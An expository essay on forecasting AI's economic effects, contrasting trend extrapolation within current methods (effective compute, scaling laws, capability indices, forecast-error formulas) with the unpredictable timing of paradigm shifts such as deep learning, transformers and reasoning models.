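# Forecasting AI's economic effects: progress within current methods and the timing of the next paradigm shift

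## The two questions and what counts as a paradigm shift

Economists, governments and AI researchers try to forecast how artificial intelligence will affect output, productivity, wages and employment. Their forecasts depend on two unknowns. The first is how far and how fast today's methods will improve. Developers now pretrain large neural networks on human data, tune them, and give them extra computation for reasoning when people use them. These methods have a long enough record for forecasters to fit trends to their progress. The second unknown is when a different method will replace or transform them. Such shifts have happened only a few times since the field began, at irregular intervals, and nobody has a trend for predicting the next one.

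A finance ministry has to forecast growth to 2036 because it must plan for pensions and debt service. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this work for Congress. Its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. That projection already includes some effect from AI. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as firms adopt generative AI more widely, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) puts the effect included at 0.1 percentage point a year. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the same outlook, AI makes output in 2036 1 percent higher than it would otherwise be. The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, which over ten years would make the economy about 12 percent larger than growth of 1.8 percent would.

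An allowance of 0.1 point for wider adoption covers only the first question. It assumes that generative AI stays roughly as firms know it. It would not cover the discovery in 2031 of a way to train machines on a hundredth of the data. CBO does estimate a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth (which includes inflation) will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The upper part of that range presumably includes the possibility of a new kind of AI, but the ministry cannot tell how much of the range's width comes from it.

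*Progress within a paradigm* is improvement from scaling, refining or extending existing methods. Forecasters track much of it through *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. A company that doubles its chips while its algorithms become three times as efficient has six times as much effective compute. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power. A *paradigm shift* is the replacement of core methods by different ones, such as a new architecture (the basic design of the network) or a new way of learning, so that old trends may no longer apply. When an event has no trend to extrapolate, forecasters use a *hazard rate*, the probability that it happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.

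*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and is the usual measure of what technology adds to growth. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention, which can take decades. A *conditional forecast* predicts one thing on the assumption that another has happened, such as GDP growth given rapid AI progress. A *mixture distribution* is the weighted sum of a forecaster's separate distributions for several possible worlds. *Deep uncertainty* exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Planners who face it often rely on *triggers*, which are observable events, fixed in advance, that set off a planned response or a review.

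### Where the distinction comes from

The vocabulary comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who had become a historian. Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean a scientific achievement that for a time gives a community of researchers its model problems and solutions. The achievement had to be unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Opticks* provided the paradigm for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Kuhn called work within a paradigm "normal science". It is cumulative because researchers pick problems they can expect to solve with techniques close to the ones they already have.

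Kuhn defined scientific revolutions as non-cumulative episodes in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one, in whole or in part. Physics textbooks taught that light was particles, then that it was waves, and then that it was photons, which have some characteristics of both. The questions physicists asked also changed. Eighteenth-century physicists looked for the pressure that light particles exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had no reason to look for.

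In Kuhn's account, revolutions can also be small. When Roentgen discovered X-rays, astronomers could add them to what they already knew, because nothing in astronomy depended on X-rays not existing. But for physicists who worked on radiation or cathode rays, the discovery violated one paradigm and created another. Whether an event counts as a revolution therefore depends on who is judging it. An engineer who has spent a career on one network design and a budget official who notices only that chatbots have improved could disagree about whether anything fundamental has happened and both be right.

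Kuhn also gave a reason not to expect revolutions on a schedule. Researchers in normal science know what they want to achieve and design their instruments for it, and real novelty appears only where their expectations fail. Repeated failures can produce a sense of crisis, which gives some warning. But *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* draws no sharp line between an unsolved puzzle and evidence against the paradigm itself. If AI test scores flattened in 2029, researchers at the time could not be sure which of these they were seeing.

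But Kuhn's concept fits AI only loosely. He used "paradigm" in several senses, and critics objected to this early on; the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Masterman in 1970. A bigger difficulty is that Kuhn's revolutions involve incompatible beliefs about nature, whereas a new network design works better or costs less than the previous one without showing it to be false. Kuhn also admitted in the preface that he had said almost nothing about technological advance or economic conditions.

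Twenty years later, the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea of a paradigm to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982). Economists then had two main accounts of technical change. In the demand-pull account, firms choose among available techniques according to market demand. In the technology-push account, inventions arise largely independently of economic activity. Dosi treated technical progress as the result of technical and economic forces interacting. In the tradition that grew from his work, a technological paradigm is a body of practice together with its equipment, a typical product design, and a shared sense among engineers of which problems deserve attention. A *trajectory* is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm. Markets and institutions help select the winning paradigm, but Dosi had no model for predicting a particular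 one.

This describes AI better than Kuhn's version does. The industry has a typical product, a common recipe for making it, and a shared belief that more computing power is worth buying, and investors have strongly influenced which recipe won. Cimoli and Dosi (1995) later used both concepts to build a theory of how firms learn, in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*. Economists often draw a trajectory as an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then slow again as the design matures. On such a curve, a forecaster who extends a line fitted to the steep stretch will overestimate later progress.

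Field (1994) writes in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* that technology's fairly stable contribution to aggregate growth masks highly discontinuous trajectories in individual sectors. Methods in one industry may stay much the same for decades until a breakthrough replaces them, while another industry is consolidating. These jumps partly average out across the economy. A smooth GDP series is therefore no evidence that paradigm shifts are rare, and a real shift in AI need not produce a visible kink in GDP.

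### DeepMind's line between evolutions and shifts

The most explicit recent attempt to distinguish a paradigm shift in AI from progress within current methods comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) examines how AI might advance from roughly human-level general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform large groups of human experts at nearly everything. Paradigm shifts are one of the four routes it considers.

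They first describe the current paradigm. Developers pretrain a large transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to predict a huge body of human-generated data. They then tune it in several stages, some of which use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Over the past year, these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Developers then freeze the parameters, so the released model no longer learns. It can still do better in use by reasoning at length before it answers, looking things up, and operating tools such as code interpreters. All of these methods, including reasoning, are part of the current paradigm.

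Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the package is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing pieces they list are much longer or near-unlimited working memory, continual learning (the ability to go on learning after release), and reliable decision-making in interactive settings. They call these *evolutions* of the paradigm because very large research communities already work on them with frontier-scale models. They describe true shifts as more drastic changes, "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", such as spiking neurons on brain-like chips, analog computing, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and explicit models of the world. They expect such shifts mainly when researchers reach the limit of what evolutions can achieve, and they call predicting them "near impossible".

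The scheme is useful, but part of that pessimism follows from the definition. If a change counts as an evolution whenever many people are already working on it at scale, then a shift is almost by definition something few people are working on, which makes it hard to see coming. A method could also change category while staying the same. If a small group developed continual learning by an unusual route and three large companies adopted it the year after, it would look like a candidate for a shift in the first year and an evolution in the second.

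The distinction is also unclear within the paper. It lists explicit world models as an example of a shift and, a page later, robust internal world models as a research direction within the current paradigm. The same discussion of evolution covers Mamba and S4, which an engineer could fairly call new architectures because they replace the transformer's central mechanism with one whose computing requirements grow more slowly as the text gets longer.

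### Four tests and three cases

A forecaster needs tests that two people could apply separately and come out with the same answer. Four seem workable.

Extrapolation depends mostly on whether the old scaling laws and trend lines still fit after the change. If they do, the forecaster can keep using them, whatever engineers call the new method.

Hardware is the test that bears most directly on investment. A method that runs well on existing chips makes existing data centres more valuable. If a method needs brain-like or analog chips instead, owners would have to write off a large share of those data centres, and the supply of new chips would take years to build up.

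Another question is whether AI is improving at the same kinds of task as before. Faster progress on familiar tasks changes the pace of a forecast, but if AI progresses on tasks that no earlier system could attempt, the forecast has to cover different occupations and industries. Existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) may miss this new kind of progress, much as the old problems of optics stopped mattering under the wave theory.

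Finally, were researchers already working on the method at scale? This is DeepMind's criterion. As a definition it has the weakness just described, but it is a reasonable measure of how much warning a forecaster could have had. Kuhn suggested footnote citations as an index, because a revolution should change which literature researchers cite.

*Deep learning, about 2010 to 2012.* Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the clearest of the three cases. The idea was decades old, and a minority of researchers had kept working on it. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs name the object in a photograph, a deep network called AlexNet failed to give the right answer in five guesses about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier contests would have been badly wrong. AlexNet was trained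 on two graphics cards made for video games, and chips of that kind then replaced ordinary processors for training neural networks. Most rival teams had been designing by hand the visual features their programs looked for, and much of that skill lost its value within a few years. The task stayed the same, at least at first.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, through a mechanism called attention. Earlier language networks read one word at a time. The lecture slides *Attention & Transformers* trace attention to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio in 2014, the year neural networks caught up with the statistical translation programs that had led for a decade. On a standard English-to-French test, the older system Moses scored 33.3 and a combination of five neural networks scored 34.8. So by 2017 the field had a large and busy community. The transformer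 also ran on the same kind of hardware as earlier networks, and it made better use of that hardware because graphics chips are good at doing many calculations at once.

The scaling test is hard to apply to the transformer, because the best-known scaling laws for language models date from 2020 and nobody could have checked them in 2017. When researchers at OpenAI fitted those laws, they found that the older recurrent networks matched transformers on the early words of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so a trend fitted to the older design would have been too low. The range of tasks also widened a great deal, though slowly. The first transformer was a translation system, and ChatGPT came five years later. In 2018, a forecaster could reasonably have classed the invention as an improvement in translation.

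*Reasoning models, 2024.* Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better when they have more computation to spend on those steps. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Sources disagree on whether these models were a paradigm shift. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) calls their rise a "notable algorithmic improvement and paradigm shift". DeepMind's scheme includes reasoning at the time of use in its description of the current paradigm, which makes the arrival of such reasoning an evolution. The *Rosetta Stone* paper has five authors, three at the research group Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind. One of the latter, Samuel Albanie, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. The disagreement probably comes from different uses of the same words rather than from a change in Albanie's view of the technology.

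By these tests, reasoning models look mostly like progress within the paradigm. They run on the same chips as earlier models. Researchers had been prompting models to think step by step since 2022, and reinforcement learning is far older. The gains came largely in mathematics, science and programming, where earlier models were already improving. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the next year.

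There are some reasons to call the arrival of reasoning models a paradigm shift. Every model that advanced the frontier in their data after that point was a reasoning model, so the older methods alone were no longer advancing it. The classic scaling laws also have no term for computation at the time of use, so forecasters had to add one. Someone who forecasts electricity demand, or the price of an hour of AI work, might reasonably treat 2024 as a break, because reasoning models moved cost from training to use. The case for calling it a shift is weak for someone who forecasts overall capability.

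| Test | Deep learning (2010–2012) | Transformer (2017) | Reasoning models (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the old trends still fit? | No | In part, judged in hindsight | Nearly, with a new input |
| Does the old hardware still serve? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the same kinds of task improve? | Yes at first | Yes at first, then far more | Mostly |
| Were many researchers already on it? | No | Yes | Yes |
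| Classification | Shift | Borderline | Progress within the paradigm |

The middle column gives reason to doubt that these tests work in real time. The transformer has probably mattered more to the economy than anything else in AI so far, but someone applying the tests with the evidence available in 2017 would have classed it as an evolution rather than a paradigm shift.

### How the definition changes the answer

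Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists past shifts with dates: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the large language model in 2017, chatbots tuned with human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models, which use chain of thought and test-time compute, in 2024. Alexander treats the list as a family tree, so the useful question about a future system is how recent an ancestor it shares with today's chatbots. Sceptics of current methods disagree about this. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning, though not from language models, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

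The gaps between the last four entries are seven, five and two years. Adding attention in 2014 and GPT-3 in 2020, the model that showed how much a language network could do from a few examples in its prompt, reduces the average gap since 2010 to a little under three years. On a list like that, shifts are routine, and the trends that forecasters extend already include several of them. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues find that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from many small, accumulated changes, and few from breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. A forecaster who defines shifts this way and extends the trend has already assumed that more of them will come at about the old rate, so adding extra progress for "the next paradigm" would count it twice.

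A coarse list gives a very different count. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who is betting on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (the recurrent networks that transformers replaced). By that standard there have been one or two shifts since 2010, depending on whether deep learning counts as one. A trend line that starts in 2018 includes none, so extending it assumes that no shift of that size will happen. Forecasters have to account for that possibility separately, with very little history to go on.

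Two people who agree about AI can therefore expect the next paradigm shift in different years, such as 2027 and 2040, because they define it differently. The definition has to come before the date, as people who bet money or reputation on the matter have found. The prediction market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the terms of a wager between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. One commenter asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes a minority of attention layers with layers of another kind. A similar Metaculus question, written by the users will_aldred and elifland, has the same date but drops the "like". Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter rule, which requires attention layers to handle most of the movement of information between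 parts of the text. Jamba is plausibly "Transformer-like" but fails Manifold's rule if one counts layers.

Even the strict wording would serve a finance ministry badly, because it tracks only the architecture. Engineers could replace attention with a cheaper mechanism without changing any trend. They could also keep the transformer but make it continue learning after release, which might change the trends completely without affecting the outcome of any of these bets. A definition for economic purposes has to include both the change of method and its effect on the trend. It could, for example, count a shift when the leading systems depend on an architecture or a way of learning that the leading systems of 2026 did not use, and scaling laws fitted before the change miss the new results by more than a margin the forecaster wrote down beforehand. Under the same rule with an earlier baseline date,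 deep learning qualifies easily. The transformer probably does too, though nobody could have shown this until some years after its introduction. Reasoning models meet the first condition but fail the second if the margin is at all generous.

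## Extrapolating progress within the current paradigm

As long as the methods of 2026 stay in place, forecasters can work from existing trends. They choose the inputs that drive progress, project them, convert the projections into a measure of what AI systems can do, and state how wrong the result could be. The inputs are the easiest part because outsiders can estimate how many chips companies buy. Each later step adds error, and the errors compound over a ten-year plan.

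### Multiplying the inputs

Genewein and colleagues build their forecast of effective compute from three inputs. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to match last year's performance. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. Ten years of tenfold growth multiplies effective compute by ten billion. Without the rounding, it would grow by a factor of 32 billion, so this small adjustment cuts the ten-year figure by a factor of about three.

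If spending stays flat from 2027 while chips and algorithms keep improving, growth falls to 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues use fourfold as a lower bound. At fourfold growth, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This case matters to finance ministries because work that AI can already do at great expense would become cheap even if the best models stopped improving.

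Published estimates differ for each factor. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, its researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman discussed the computing power behind the largest training runs growing 5 times a year, with growth slowing to between 2.5 and 3 times a year once companies stopped making the runs longer. Dividing 2.5 and 5 by the hardware factor gives spending growth of about 1.7 and 3.3 times a year. For algorithms, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a rate of 2.1 times a year in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of 6 and a range from 1 to 50. For hardware, Gundlach and colleagues use a version of Moore's law equivalent to 1.4 times a year. The high hardware value used below, 1.6, is an assumption.

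| Factor | Low | Central | High | Yearly growth in effective compute if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 10.5 to 12 |
| Spending | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7.7 to 14.9 |
| Algorithms | 2.1 | 3 | 6 | 7.9 to 22.5 |
| All three together | 5 | 11.25 | 32 | 5 to 32 |

After ten years, the all-low case multiplies effective compute by ten million and the all-high case by a million billion. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, a reasonable range would be growth of about 7 to 23 times a year. But the errors are probably related. Some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, so a slump in spending would also slow algorithmic progress. AI that speeds up AI research could raise several factors at once, while shortages of data, money or energy would lower them.

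### From computing power to capability

Effective compute is still only an input. To get from there to what a model can do, forecasters usually begin with a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the *loss*, a measure of the model's error when it predicts the next fragment of text, and C is the computing power used in training. E is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes. A and α come from fitting the formula to real training runs. In their own small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found an α of 0.093, and they cite other studies with values up to 0.154. The gap looks small, but at 0.093 a developer needs about 1,700 times as much computing to halve the removable error, and at 0.154 only about 90 times. With tenfold growth in effective compute, halving would take a little over three years in the first case and just under two in the second. Part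 of the difference comes from the text and the way each team split it into fragments, so nobody should carry an exponent from one dataset to another.

Scaling laws can also fail outside the range where researchers fitted them, even without a change of paradigm. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, concluded that developers should put most of their extra computing into larger models and relatively little into more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which is now known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small models in the first study. The two recipes give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team tested, but increasingly different results at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the old recipe would have taken 3.7 times as much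 computing as the new one for the same performance.

Loss does not tell a forecaster whether a model can audit a set of accounts. Benchmarks come closer, but each covers a narrow band of difficulty, and a test that separates the models of 2023 gives every model of 2026 nearly full marks. Ho and colleagues' answer was to stitch 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α (unrelated to the exponent above), and fitted

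score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. One unit higher, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, it scores 73 percent. An old model and a new one may never take the same test, but models released between them have taken both the old tests and the newer ones, and this overlap puts everything on one scale.

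Although the fit uses no information about dates or computing power, the estimated capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single capability score leaves out some specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

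Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In data that run to mid-August 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in those data, 162.5, in June 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier for people outside the field to understand than points. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates were about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's researchers saw a possible change in the time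 horizon's doubling time in 2024, from seven months to four. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, gives five to seven months. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, a seven-month doubling time would produce a time horizon of about four working weeks two years later, while a four-month doubling time would produce one of about half a working year.

The stitched scale and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on the stitched scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In their fit, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the horizon doubling every four or five months. Extending their line to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

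Both measures are running short of hard tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of the company's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR can measure without new tasks. On a benchmark for reproducing results, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Stitching helps only while people keep adding harder benchmarks, and the newest ones give the least reliable readings. Hardly any model scores well on them yet, so Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates how difficult they are. A trend can therefore appear to change because the tests have run out.

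### How far off a trend can be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the error of a trend forecast should grow. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects it t years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

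K² × (t + t²/m)

where K² is the variance of the yearly shocks. The first term, t, comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second, t²/m, comes from getting the drift wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of the projection. The two terms are equal when t equals m. Someone who forecasts further ahead than the length of the record is therefore mostly at the mercy of a badly known slope. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few observations, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve.

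They tested this on cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyethylene and Japanese beer. At each possible past date, they fitted the drift to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tends to carry into the next. Once they allowed for this correlation, the predicted and actual error distributions matched well. Longer records gave better forecasts. At long horizons, real progress was slightly slower than forecast, although the evidence for this is weak.

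*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on cumulative production and found that they did only slightly better than simple time trends.

Two features of the data make it risky to apply to AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster doesn't know during a boom which group a technology will end up in. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies have larger shocks, and AI is improving very fast.

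The Epoch Capabilities Index has enough history for a worked example. From September 2024 to June 2026, the record scores at the end of each quarter were 136.6, 142.7, 144.6, 147.5, 150.0, 155.1, 158.6 and 162.5. The seven quarterly changes (m = 7) average 3.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Projecting eight quarters ahead (t = 8) gives 192 points for June 2028. The formula gives t + t²/m = 17.1, and the 90 percent range is 192 plus or minus 12. Farmer and Lafond's correction for correlated shocks widens it to plus or minus 15, or about one year of progress in either direction. Five years ahead, the corrected range is plus or minus 33 points.

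These ranges are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested yearly costs, but this index is quarterly and has its own measurement error (Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166). Their correction is also only approximate for such a short record, and the formula assumes that the same process continues.

### How such forecasts have done

In the best-known early test, forecasters underestimated AI progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned predictions from paid forecasters in 2021. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. The forecasters relied more on judgement than on fitted trends, since both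 benchmarks were new and there was almost no history to extend.

Trend forecasts from 2025 have done much better so far. Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's index, if one uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to match the two scales. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate predicts a score of 161 on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5. By mid-August the forecast had risen to 163.3, but no newer model in the data had beaten Fable 5, so the forecast went from slightly low to slightly high in two months. Because the record score rises only when a better model is released, a forecast's measured accuracy depends partly on the day it is checked.

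Progress in mathematics came sooner than people who take trends seriously had expected. In the 2025 Epoch AI podcast, one speaker thought it most likely that AI would do most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could already cite a proof, built with AI, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can blow up in finite time. One early success is weak evidence, but it suggests that a smooth general index can hide much faster progress in one field.

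Forecasts of an imminent plateau have fared worse. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's apparent exponential was an S-curve about to flatten. According to FAI, models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the same day kept the trend going. Two models released on one day cannot rule out an S-curve, but the later records on Epoch AI's index are better evidence against an early plateau. People also repeat stories about sceptics being wrong more readily than stories about enthusiasts being wrong. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, and one year in which extrapolating the trend worked well does not change that.

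### Trends that cross a change of method

Progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the record score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. In the September 2026 data, scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models.

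The estimated start of the acceleration, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1, so the two do not line up neatly. Ho and colleagues found the same date with their own method, but that method also falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI suggests two causes, reasoning models and the leading companies' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, but these overlap too much to separate using the data.

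But the change now looks too large to dismiss. A trend line drawn in September 2024 was only slightly off over its first year, so reasoning models looked like ordinary progress. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models reaches about 144 points when extended to June 2026, while the record is 162.5. At the old rate, closing that gap would have taken about three more years. This strengthens the case for calling 2024 a break in the trend, even though the chips and the basic network stayed the same. It also shows that a year is too short to judge whether a new method has broken a trend.

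How well a forecast made at the end of June 2024 would have anticipated progress to mid-2026 depends on when its data begin. Applied to a quarterly record starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula would have forecast 136 points, with a 90 percent range from 117 to 155. The outcome was well above that range. The record was nearly flat because it started after the last leap, and a forecaster who relies on such a record will be overconfident. A record starting at the end of 2021 would have included the leaps to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, giving a forecast of 147 and a range from 114 to 179. That range contains the outcome, but it is wide enough to also include both near-stagnation and faster progress than actually occurred.

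Possible breaks in the trend keep appearing, and most deserve some suspicion. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, it scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Depending on which model one chooses as the turning point, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 estimate rests on a single jump. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored within about a point of the old trend line, and on Epoch AI's public index Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend.

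### Many small gains or a few large ones

Of the three inputs, algorithmic efficiency is the one whose trend could include past paradigm shifts. A threefold improvement each year might be the sum of hundreds of small refinements, which is the view Genewein and colleagues take. It might also come mostly from one or two inventions, in which case a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming another such invention.

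Most of this argument concerns an estimate from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which compared many published language models and estimated that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that total. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older recurrent network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold, because some of the components solve the same problem.

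That left almost all of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained transformers and the older LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach one level of loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. Extending the curves to the computing power of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to the transformer. Chinchilla scaling adds a factor of 3.7 and the smaller improvements together about 2.6, for a total near 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together for 88 percent.

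These percentages are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves must be extrapolated across about a million-fold increase in computing power to reach 2023. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would therefore change the result a lot. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on better data, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models. Their total still differs from the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5, a gap that could include many small gains.

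The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most inventions can be small even if one large invention produces most of the gain. The experiments also explain how a single invention can look like steady progress for years. When one design improves faster with scale than another, each increase in computing power widens the gap between them. The computing power used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Without any new invention, that growth raises the measured advantage of a transformer with one later refinement (a design called mixture of experts) over an LSTM by 63 percent a year. The same refinement's advantage over a plain transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

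This changes the flat-spending case, in which computing power grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year. By the same arithmetic, the advantage over the LSTM would then grow by about 15 percent a year, so the factor of 3 for algorithms would probably shrink too. If it fell to 1.5, effective compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, and the ten-year total would fall from 3.4 million to about 3,300. The warning applies mainly to training better models. Genewein and colleagues base their falling price for a fixed job partly on the cost of running models, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

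A forecaster who extends a past trend and then adds a paradigm shift risks counting that shift twice. The average rate of progress from 2012 to 2023 includes gains from the transformer, so extending it to 2036 assumes either a successor of similar size or continued growth in computing that keeps increasing the transformer's gains. A forecaster should write down the reference design and the dates before adding the effects of a new paradigm.

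### A measure tied to one method

The choice of measure can also tie a forecast to one paradigm. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the best guide to AI progress is perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, reasons that pretraining creates the intelligence that later methods merely harness. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports results in terms of loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Loss on OpenAI's private test code was reportedly about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Loss is attractive to forecasters because it is continuous, does not run out of questions as a benchmark does, and is the quantity that scaling laws predict.

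Jared Kaplan, whose team fitted the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, and each company measures it on its own code, so companies' figures are not comparable. Kaplan also worries that if loss were capped to limit AI development, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

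Someone who tracked only loss in 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index and o1 scores 142.5. The gap on Epoch AI's public index is similar, about 14 points, or a year of progress at the current rate.

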